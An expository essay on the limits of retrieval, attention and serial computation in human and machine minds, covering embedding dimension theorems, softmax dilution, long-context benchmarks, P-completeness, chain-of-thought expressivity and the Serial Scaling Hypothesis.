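Search software has a version of the relevance problem that researchers can measure. In embedding-based retrieval, a neural network called an encoder turns each document into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers, and turns the user's query into another. The software returns the documents whose vectors best match the query's. It computes the document vectors in advance, so searches are fast even in very large collections. Many AI systems use this method to fetch information that their parameters don't hold.

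Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that the length of the vectors limits which sets of documents a search can return. Suppose there are n documents and d numbers in each vector, and a user might want any set of k documents. Let 2γ be the smallest gap in score between a document that belongs in the answer and one that doesn't. Then

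C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets of k documents. Each set needs its own query vector, and vectors for different sets must be at least 2γ apart or the gaps in score would be too small. Balls of radius γ around these vectors therefore don't overlap, and all of them must fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing the volumes gives the formula.

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions for a search to be able to return every possible pair of documents, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000.

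To test real models, the team built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 documents, each listing things that a fictional person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes quokkas?" Exactly two documents answer each query. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, which form 1,035 pairs, so the queries call for nearly every pair. Bracher and Vakulenko (2026), in *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity*, list the scores and add two methods of a different kind, SEAL and MINDER:

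| Method | Share of correct documents in the top 2 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic (1,024 numbers per vector) | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Gemini Embed (3,072) | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Promptriever (4,096) | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors per document) | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 85.7% | 93.6% |
| SEAL, best version | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| MINDER, best version without ideal questions | 95.8% | 99.0% |

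These queries are simple enough for a child, and BM25, a decades-old method that mainly counts matching words, beats every single-vector model on them by a wide margin. The theorem doesn't explain why those models fail, since they had many times more numbers per vector than the task requires. When Weller and colleagues had a computer adjust the vectors directly, without an encoder, 12 numbers per vector were enough for all the pairs among the 46 documents.

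The theorem is also less restrictive than it looks. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, showed that the length needed for nearly the largest possible gap grows in proportion to k × log n. If k stays the same, going from a million documents to a trillion only about doubles the required length. If the gap can be arbitrarily small, 2k + 1 numbers are enough for any number of documents, but the gap may then be too small for a computer to use.

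Bangachev and colleagues also cast doubt on a forecast by Weller and colleagues, who had adjusted vectors directly for small collections using a common training method called InfoNCE. From those results, Weller and colleagues extrapolated that vectors of 4,096 numbers could retrieve every pair of documents from a collection of at most about 250 million. Bangachev and colleagues found that another training method succeeds with much shorter vectors, so the forecast partly reflects the choice of method.

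The encoder now looks like the main problem. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors of 20 datasets fixed and calculated a good query vector for each question directly. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved over 95% of the correct documents, while trained encoders rarely reached 50%. On LIMIT, one encoder scored perfectly on its training queries but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for new ones, even though every correct document had appeared in training.

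Wikum and colleagues also proved that learning a good encoder can be hard in principle. They constructed a task that a small neural network can perform perfectly, but on which a broad class of learning methods needs exponentially many steps to do much better than guessing. In this task, changing one word of a query can completely change which documents are relevant. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that real queries behave this way.

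Engineers can avoid much of the difficulty by storing a vector for each token, which lets the software match individual words. With this method, Wikum and colleagues reached 99.8% on new LIMIT queries after training. According to *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026), a single vector would have to be exponentially long for some tasks, while a set of vectors stays manageable. *NeoMME* (2026) points out that with multiple vectors, storage grows with the number of tokens and scoring takes longer, and that the theory doesn't show they are better for every task.

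SEAL and MINDER use a language model to generate phrases that should occur in the right documents, then look those phrases up in an index. They are less reliable when wording is ambiguous. When Bracher and Vakulenko added documents that shared words with the correct ones but meant something else, these methods found only 51% of the correct documents, and BM25 found 21%.

The most reliable method is to have a capable model read everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes when given all 46 documents and 1,000 queries at once. Reading billions of documents this way would take far too much computation, so search companies typically use a fast method to pick out candidates and a slower model to rank them. The single-vector limit therefore applies to one type of algorithm, and removing it requires more storage and computing time.

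### The burden of knowledge

People cope with too much knowledge by dividing it among themselves. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argues that innovation gets harder as knowledge accumulates, because each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but both choices reduce what each of them can do alone, so they rely more on teams. Jones tested six predictions of this theory on records of individual inventors and found evidence for all of them. The theory also fits the trends towards longer doctorates and more academic collaboration, and it implies slower economic growth in the long run.

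New theories can reduce the burden of knowledge when they replace old ones, but only partly. A reader of the essay *against the burden of knowledge* objected that students still learn Newton's mechanics despite Einstein's later theories, and that anyone developing a better theory must master the current one to show why theirs is better.

Specialisation also makes it harder to combine ideas. If a million facts are split evenly among 100 specialists, only 1% of all pairs and 0.01% of all triples consist of facts known to the same person. Specialists can combine the rest only through conversation, reading or luck.

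An AI system avoids much of this burden because engineers can copy what it has learnt, whereas each new doctor has to be trained from the beginning. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, which a fast office network can copy in about two minutes. The training cost per copy falls as the number of copies grows. Running the copies is also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that trend continued, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years.

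A thousand identical copies of an AI model contain the same knowledge as one, and if developers train them in different specialities, the copies have to work as a team. But a single large model already covers far more fields than any person, so it has access to many of the pairs of facts that are split between human specialists, though it still needs a way to pick out the few worth pursuing.

That selection may be the most lasting constraint. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that new ideas come from combining old ones, and that the possible combinations multiply so fast that growth ultimately depends on how many of them people have the resources to develop. On this view, accumulating knowledge leads to a rate limit. A system with more computing power or better judgement works through promising combinations sooner, and each success supplies material for more. Knowledge would impose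 a level limit only if the useful combinations ran out, or if finding the next one took more resources than any system had.

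## Attention and how much can be considered at once

A mind that has to pick a few promising ideas from a huge number is also limited by how many it can consider at once. Attention means selecting a small part of the available information to process. People can attend to very little at a time. Transformers can compare a million tokens with one another, but they also have limits.

### Two decisions at once

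Hirsch, Koch and Bock (2026), in *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts*, asked 44 people to answer two simple questions in quick succession. A digit or letter appeared on the left of a screen, and people pressed a key to classify the digit as odd or even, or the letter as a vowel or consonant. Between 50 and 2,000 milliseconds later, a second digit or letter appeared on the right, and they classified that too. The shorter the gap, the longer people took to give the second answer. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

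The standard explanation divides each task into perceiving the stimulus, choosing a response and carrying it out. The brain can perceive one stimulus while it chooses a response to another, but it can choose only one response at a time. Suppose the three stages take 100, 200 and 100 milliseconds, so either task alone takes 400. If the second stimulus appears 50 milliseconds after the first, the brain finishes perceiving it at 150 milliseconds but cannot start choosing a response until 300, when the first choice is complete. The second response then takes 550 milliseconds instead of 400. If the gap is 200 milliseconds or more, the second response is not delayed.

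*Parallel and serial task processing in the PRP paradigm* describes how the psychologist Harold Pashler tested where the queue forms by manipulating each stage in turn. In the example above, blurring the second stimulus could add up to 150 milliseconds to the time needed to perceive it without delaying the answer, because the extra time would fall within the wait. Making the choice harder would delay the answer by the full extra time. Pashler concluded that the bottleneck was most likely in choosing the response.

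Psychologists still disagree about why making one choice delays another. In one rival theory, the brain works on both choices at once but must split a fixed capacity between them. In another, it could make both choices in parallel but makes them in turn to stop one task from interfering with the other. In that case, making them in turn is a strategy, and the underlying limit could be looser than the delay suggests. Practice also improves performance on two tasks at once, and *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice* reviews evidence that practised people bring the information for both tasks to mind more efficiently.

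### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) measure the speed of human behavior in bits per second. They count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits each key, and convert the count to bits. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

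"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" reports similar rates for tasks that finger speed does not limit. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One champion inspected a cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, which means he took in 11.8 bits per second.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
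| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The senses take in far more information than people act on. Zheng and Meister estimate that each of the 6 million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion for the whole eye, which is about a hundred million times the rate of behaviour. The ratio is smaller at the optic nerve, whose capacity they put at 100 million bits per second or less. *The restless brain* puts that capacity at only a million bits per second, and conscious awareness at 100 or less. Even by these last two figures, people act on no more than a ten-thousandth of what leaves the eye.

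"Ten bits per second" is a round number for estimates that differ tenfold, partly because researchers count different things. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second when measured by its sounds and about 13 when measured by its words. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. He still found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that all the measurements come from people using their bodies to complete fixed tasks, so a faster internal stream of plans or meanings remains possible.

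A low information rate in behaviour is also poor evidence of how good the thinking behind it is. A choice among 32 legal chess moves carries at most 5 bits, whether a beginner makes it at once or a grandmaster makes a better one after half an hour. Zheng and Meister argue that the more important limit is inside the brain, where thinking seems to follow one strand at a time. Even grandmasters examine possible lines of play one after another, though examining them all at once would be a great advantage.

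Researchers have suggested that the human limit on how much can be considered at once is inherited from early animals, whose nervous systems steered them towards food. An animal is in one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it had no use for following several paths at once. Machines don't have this history. When programs played the video game *StarCraft* against people, the organisers had to slow the programs to a human rate of action to make the contest fair.

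### Limits that shape intelligence

Limits on how much people can consider at once may also have made them more intelligent in some respects. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces several human abilities to shortages of time, computation and communication. People who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived, so evolution favoured learners who start with good assumptions. The language model GPT-3 did not have to learn from so few examples. Its developers trained it on over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech.

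People can do only a limited amount of computation, so they tend to break problems into parts. A computer can solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves, using an enormous table of shortest paths. The fastest people need about 50 moves, but their methods fit into a short booklet and have intermediate goals such as completing one side. People also cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they developed language, teaching and writing.

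In a 2017 essay, *Living Together: Mind and Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Neil Lawrence expressed the communication shortage as the rate at which a system computes divided by the rate at which it can communicate. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common but very rough estimate, and communicates 10 bits per second, its ratio is 10¹⁴. An H100 chip performs about as many operations per second but can send 400 billion bits per second over a fast network link, so its ratio is about 2,500. At one bit per operation, the chip would need 42 minutes to transmit one second of its work, and the person would need three million years.

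Because people have so little capacity to communicate, they must guess what others already know and send only what is missing. Jiang notes that a few words can convey a great deal between speakers who share a language and a history. Limited capacity plausibly produces useful abstractions. Morris and colleagues found something similar in language models, which began to rely on general patterns once their storage was full.

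But this account explains where human abilities came from, not whether a mind that could handle more information at once would lack them. Griffiths expects machines without our limits to have a different "flavor" of intelligence. He also notes that developers may want human-like learning where data are scarce, as in cosmology. Developers can impose a bottleneck on a machine when it helps and remove it when it doesn't, which people cannot do with their own minds.

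### How a transformer selects

Attention in a transformer works by comparing lists of numbers. For each token, the model multiplies its current list by three learned tables of numbers to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query represents what would be useful to this token, the key represents what a token offers to others, and the value is the information it passes on. To update one token, the model then does the following:

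1. Multiply its query by the key of each token it may attend to, number by number, and add up the results. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of the query, gives the score.
2. Raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divide each result by the total. This function, softmax, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. Multiply each value by its weight, and add them up.

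For all tokens together, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are tables whose rows are the queries, keys and values. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Because the weights come from powers of e, a small difference in score makes a large difference in weight.

Each layer contains many such mechanisms, called heads, which work in parallel and can select different things. Tokens don't have to queue as items do in human attention, because each has its own query and the hardware can process them all together. The amount of computation depends on the number of comparisons. A text of n tokens has n² pairs, so a million tokens need 10¹² scores per head in every layer. Most language models need about half that number, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

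Attention's share of a model's computation depends on the length of the text. In a model with 100 layers, 100 heads per layer and queries of 128 numbers, which would have roughly 200 billion parameters, attention over 10,000 tokens needs about 6% as much computation as everything else. Over a million tokens, it needs about six times as much. Because attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length, a thousand times more computing power for attention would extend a very long text only 32-fold. This growth is much milder than combinatorial growth, but it means very long texts require a lot of computation.

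### How attention gets diluted

A longer text also contains more irrelevant tokens, which take weight away from the relevant ones. Suppose one token is relevant and its score is 10 higher than that of every other token. Its weight is

e¹⁰ ÷ (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

Suppose softmax attention gives one relevant token a score 10 points higher than the other tokens, which all score the same. The relevant token then gets e¹⁰, or about 22,026, times the weight of each other token. That is about 96% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only about 2% in a text of a million.

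| Tokens in the text | Weight on the relevant token | Score advantage needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 18% | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 13.8 |

As the last column shows, each tenfold increase in length raises the required advantage by only 2.3, so a model that learns to separate relevant from irrelevant tokens a little more sharply can handle a much longer text. Even if the relevant token gets a small weight, a later layer could still detect its value if the irrelevant values point in random directions, because they largely cancel out when added together.

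Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that dilution must eventually happen. If the highest and lowest scores in a head differ by at most δ, no token can have a weight above

e^(δ/θ) ÷ n

where θ is the temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax and is normally 1. For any fixed δ and θ, this limit falls to zero as n grows. The proof assumes that the temperature is above zero and that tokens come from a finite vocabulary. It also assumes that the model consists only of softmax attention and continuous functions applied to each token separately. Under these conditions the scores stay within fixed bounds however long the text is.

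A small model with one attention head was trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It concentrated its attention on the right item in sets of that size, but as the set size was repeatedly doubled, its attention weights spread out until they were nearly equal.

The theorem doesn't give the text length at which this starts to matter. In a file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average δ of 5.8 across the heads of Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models. At that average, the formula limits any one token to 8% of the weight in that file and 0.03% in a text of a million tokens. But the largest δ they found was 32.74, and a head with that spread could give one token most of the weight among 100 trillion, though only if all the others had the lowest score. Even so, the theorem seems compatible with a few sharp heads working well at any length developers are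 likely to use.

Lowering the temperature makes attention sharper. At a temperature of one half, a score advantage of 10 acts like an advantage of 20, and the relevant token's weight among a million tokens rises from 2.2% to 99.8%. Veličković and colleagues propose adjusting the temperature while the model runs, and call this an ad hoc remedy. If an irrelevant token has the highest score, a lower temperature makes the mistake worse. *SSA* (2025) describes this opposite failure, in which one very large score draws all the attention to its token, relevant or not, and proposes a different scoring function.

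### What happens in long texts

Tests of language models confirm that accuracy falls as texts get longer, often well before they reach the maximum length that developers advertise. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one sentence in texts of different lengths. The sentence might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. The sentence and the question share almost no words, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Of 13 models advertised as handling at least 128,000 tokens, 11 scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as on short texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

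A harder test, MRCR, contains several nearly identical requests in one long conversation, and the model must reproduce the answer to a particular one, such as the sixth poem on the same subject. Google reported in November 2025 that on the version with eight such requests, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 77% on conversations of up to 128,000 tokens but scored 26.3% at a million. Anthropic reported that on the same test at a million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%. Anthropic released these two models just over four months apart, so a large part of the loss at that length was not a fixed property of language models. These are the companies' own results, and the test measures finding a passage, which is easier than reasoning about everything in a long text.

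Dilution is also only part of the explanation. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Yufeng Du and colleagues tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew longer, even when the models could recite all the relevant information perfectly. It also fell when the researchers masked the irrelevant tokens so that no attention could go to them, which dilution cannot explain. The models may have had too little training on relevant material that appears so far into a text.

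### Ways around the cost

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the others. If each token attends to the previous 4,096, a million tokens need about 4 billion scores per head in each layer instead of 500 billion, but information from further back can reach a token only indirectly, through later layers. A better method chooses the tokens by their content. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) found that this can greatly narrow the spread of scores among the remaining tokens, which makes the calculation more stable, whereas a fixed pattern does so only in some cases. DeepSeek's V3.2 model (2025) uses a small scoring step that takes little compute to pick 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. That step still scores every pair, and if it fails to pick the one token that matters, the main attention calculation leaves that token out.

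Linear attention replaces softmax with a function that lets the model add each token to a running summary of fixed size, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the input. However, a summary of 128 by 128 numbers can keep at most 128 independent keys perfectly separate, so a head cannot exactly retrieve whichever of a million tokens it needs. Many designers therefore combine linear layers with a few layers of full attention.

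Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved in 2022 that no one can compute full attention in much less than n² steps if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which implies ETH, is true. If the refutation of ETH holds, SETH is also false and the proof no longer settles whether a faster method is possible, though the refutation has not led to one.

A model can also keep most of its material in an external memory and retrieve passages when it needs them, but then it cannot notice a connection between two passages unless the search returns both. Dividing the text among copies of the model has a similar drawback. If 100 copies read 10,000 tokens each, the number of comparisons falls a hundredfold, but most pairs of tokens are then split between copies, like facts split between human specialists. The copies can connect them only through what they report to one another, and those reports have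 to be short for the division to save any work.

### Does every mind have this bottleneck?

Every finite system has to select what it considers, because combinations of facts multiply too fast to consider them all. But designs differ enormously in how much they can consider at once. The human queue probably reflects the history of animal brains, and the dilution of attention follows from softmax at a fixed temperature. Neither limit applies to the other system, which is strong evidence that both are specific to their designs.

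A system can also make better use of limited attention. Mathematicians who have proved a lemma can refer to it by name and stop thinking about its proof, which frees their attention for something else. Writing things down also helps. The machine that Alan Turing described in 1936 looks at one symbol at a time and has only a fixed list of rules, yet with an unlimited tape to write on, it can carry out any computation that a modern computer can. Considering little at once therefore slows a system down, because it must do in sequence what a wider one could do simultaneously, but it doesn't limit what the system can work out with enough external memory.

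## Steps that must be done one after another

Some work has to be done in sequence, however much a system can consider at once. The serial depth of a task is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. Adding a million numbers has a serial depth of only 20, because a system can add separate pairs at the same time, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and repeat until one total remains.

Rule 110, a simple simulation, seems to require a long series of steps done one after another. It starts with a row of black and white cells. Eight rules give each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. A computer with enough processors can update a whole row at once, but getting from the first row to the millionth takes 999,999 updates in order, and nobody knows a general way to skip most of them.

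### Amdahl's law

Most jobs are a mixture of serial and parallel work. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that the serial part limits how much extra processors can help. If a fraction s of the work is serial and N processors share the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, and 5 of those hours are spent on steps that must be done one after another. More processors can shrink the other 95 hours almost to nothing, but the job will always take at least 5 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed a factor of 20.

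| Processors | Speed-up with 5% serial work |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 |

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size, but John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger jobs. If a machine with 1,000 processors spends 5% of its time on serial work and keeps all its processors busy for the other 95%, a single processor would take about 950 times as long to do the same job. But extra processors still don't speed up a long sequence of steps in which each step depends on the one before.

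### Problems that resist parallel computing

Computer scientists use the name NC for the class of problems they call efficiently parallel. A problem is in NC if, at size n, it can be solved in a number of rounds that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Adding n numbers is in NC, since it takes about log n rounds. Every problem in NC is also in P, the class of problems that a single processor can solve efficiently.

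P-complete problems are the problems in P that seem hardest to split among parallel processors. A parallel computer can quickly translate any problem in P into any P-complete problem, so a fast parallel method for one of them would put all of P in NC. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates from its inputs. Working through the gates in order is easy, but each gate may need the results of earlier ones. Predicting Rule 110 is also P-complete.

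According to *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995), P-complete problems all appear to lack highly parallel solutions. This is a conjecture, usually written NC ≠ P. Krötzsch (2019) writes in the lecture slides *Complexity Theory* that "Nobody knows" whether every problem in P is efficiently parallelisable.

The evidence that some problems must be solved one step after another is mostly that many people have tried and failed to parallelize them. *Parallel complexity theory*, a set of course notes, points out that a few failed attempts on one problem are poor evidence that it is sequential. P-completeness makes the evidence stronger, because every failure on one P-complete problem is also evidence about all the others.

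The conjecture also puts only a loose limit on actual running times. If someone found a way to solve a P-complete problem in √n rounds instead of n, that would not put the problem in NC, but it would cut the rounds from a million to a thousand when n = 1,000,000. A method that takes (log n)⁵ rounds counts as efficiently parallel, yet it needs about three million rounds for the same n.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

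A transformer processes all the tokens it has been given in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. A longer text makes this computation wider but no deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, worked out what this implies. They compared transformers with TC⁰, a class of problems inside NC. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input size, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The gates are threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a set number. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

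1. For a text of n tokens, each number inside the transformer has at most some constant times log n bits. That is enough to record the position of any token.
2. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can do the arithmetic of one layer on such numbers, including attention's sums over all n tokens.
3. The transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a circuit of fixed depth can do everything it does in one pass.

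This part is proved without relying on any conjecture, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to numbers far more precise than any practical model uses. Most limits on what transformers can do in one pass do rely on conjectures. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as nearly everyone believes, then no fixed transformer can exactly solve systems of linear equations of every size in one pass. But nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, or even that any problem in NP lies outside TC⁰. The result also applies only to large enough inputs, so a transformer may still solve all the cases people care about.

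Merrill and Sabharwal suggest, more speculatively, that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Recurrent neural networks, the standard design for language before transformers, read one token at a time and update an internal state after each. Their depth grows with the length of the text, but the updates must happen in order, which makes training slow on parallel chips. Developers gave up that depth so they could train on far more text.

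### Writing out the steps

A transformer can get the depth back by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the next token can build on that result with another pass through all the layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much this adds for an input of n tokens:

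| Steps written | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most, problems that need only about log n bits of working memory |
| About n | Among others, everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof that the last class includes all of P shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The transformer uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote at its current place on the tape. The construction needs slightly idealised attention and a small change to how a standard transformer rescales its numbers. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. A chain whose length is a high power of n would also be far too long to run.

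In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved that if a trained model's chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler, the model can do no better than the best fixed-depth circuit. They call that circuit's accuracy the "ceiling" of the task, and training cannot raise it.

One of their tests resembles a shell game with five cups. The model gets a list of shuffles, each chosen from 60 allowed rearrangements, and must name the rearrangement that has the same effect as the whole list. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after every shuffle were right at every length tested, from 8 to 128 shuffles. When the researchers erased these running results, accuracy fell to chance, or 1 in 60. Models trained without writing them down handled only short lists, though extra layers let them handle somewhat longer ones.

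He and colleagues call this task "maximally serial", but the term means only that fixed-depth circuits can do no better than guess on long lists, if the usual conjectures hold. Shuffles can be combined in pairs, like numbers, so 128 of them need only seven rounds. A network that repeated its layers a few more times for longer lists could do the task without writing anything down.

They also erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain didn't reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. This is good evidence that these models rely on their chains to solve the problems. It doesn't show that the problems require long chains, because nobody knows the ceiling for competition mathematics and a differently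 trained model might need fewer steps.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim about serial depth in AI. It argues that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

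Formally, they call a problem "inherently serial" if it lies outside NC (which they call TC), and they assume that NC ≠ P. Their hypothesis is that four kinds of problem are inherently serial in this sense. The support for each differs:

- **Cellular automata.** These are grids of cells that follow local rules, as in Rule 110. Predicting some of them is P-complete, so this case is as secure as the conjecture.
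- **Many-body mechanics.** Balls that bounce off one another and off walls can act as the logic gates of a computer, so predicting their motion is as hard as predicting a program.
- **Sequential decisions.** Liu and colleagues constructed decision problems in which any parallel rule for choosing actions can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case. Real decisions may be much easier.
- **Mathematical questions.** A word problem can be drawn as a network of calculations that depend on one another, which resembles the circuit value problem.

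The last case is the weakest because a typical school word problem takes only a few steps, although someone could write one that describes a circuit with a million gates.

The paper's practical evidence comes from other people's experiments. In one, neural networks learnt to control a simulated humanoid body, and increasing the number of layers from 4 to 8 worked better than making the layers 16 times as wide. In another, language models did better on mathematics with one long chain of reasoning than with a majority vote among short ones that used the same number of tokens in total. These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that the tasks lie outside NC, since extra depth can also help with problems that can be solved in parallel.

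Liu and colleagues also proved a surprising theorem about diffusion models, which generate most AI images and videos. A diffusion model starts from random noise and runs a neural network many times, removing a little noise each time. This looks like a long serial computation. The theorem states that if such a model, built on a fixed-depth network, can solve a problem reliably, then the problem is in TC⁰, even if the model takes infinitely many steps. The argument is short:

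1. An earlier theorem shows that the error from using only T steps shrinks roughly in proportion to d/T, where d is the number of dimensions in which correct outputs can vary.
2. If d doesn't grow with the size of the problem, some fixed number of steps is already enough to be right more often than not.
3. A fixed number of runs through a fixed-depth network still has a fixed depth.
4. A majority vote among many copies, run in parallel, removes the remaining errors.

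The theorem makes the strong assumption that the network removes noise almost perfectly at every noise level. If a problem has only one right answer, a perfect network would reveal it on the first run. The theorem therefore leaves open what an imperfect network could achieve over many steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a network trained for some other purpose could in principle carry out any computation in the same loop.

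Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a more favourable result for diffusion models that write text by filling in blanks. A model that fills blanks in random order and always predicts perfectly can solve only shallow problems. But if it can choose which blanks to fill first, and revise them later, it can solve everything a transformer with a chain of thought can, with some overhead. It can also be faster: in their example, an arithmetic expression takes eleven steps in sequence but three when the model works out separate parts at the same time.

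Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of the hypothesis in *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*. They trained models to continue short videos of balls bouncing in a box. With one ball, a program can calculate the position at any later moment directly, by extending the ball's path in a straight line through a row of mirror-image boxes and reflecting the end point back into the original box. With five balls, each collision changes which collisions follow, so the events form a chain.

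To measure errors, the team took the balls' positions and velocities from a generated frame, ran an exact simulator for five frames, and compared the result with the video. Standard diffusion models, which generate all the frames together, became less accurate on longer videos of five balls. They stayed accurate with one ball, so length alone didn't cause the errors. Increasing the number of noise-removal steps helped up to about 50 but not consistently beyond that. Adding layers helped more than widening them, up to about 30 layers. The same network kept the error low and nearly constant when it generated the frames in order.

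This is the best direct evidence for the hypothesis, although it comes from some of the same researchers and covers only one artificial task. It also shows that the limit depends on how developers use a network, since the network that failed when it generated everything all at once did much better when it worked in order.

### How long a chain takes

A language model that generates 100 tokens a second needs 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours, to write a chain of a million tokens. A data centre with a million chips could write many such chains in that time, but it couldn't finish any one of them sooner unless it generated each token faster. Liu and colleagues show that a model needs far fewer sequential steps to process a passage in training than to generate one. A model with 96 layers can process a training passage of 32,768 tokens in 96 steps, one for each layer. To generate a passage of that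 length, it needs 96 steps for every token, or over three million in total.

| Tokens per second | A million tokens | A billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 2,500 | 7 minutes | 4.6 days |

The two faster speeds are already possible for some models. In May 2025 the chipmaker Cerebras announced that it had run Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at more than 2,500 tokens a second. In February 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model that runs on Cerebras chips, generated more than 1,000 tokens a second. These are the companies' own figures for models chosen or designed for speed.

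Memory usually limits speed first. To generate one token, a chip has to read from memory every parameter the model uses for that token. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 70 gigabytes, and an H100 chip can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it can produce at most 48 tokens a second for one chain. The chip can serve many users with each reading of the parameters, which raises its total output but doesn't speed up any one user's chain.

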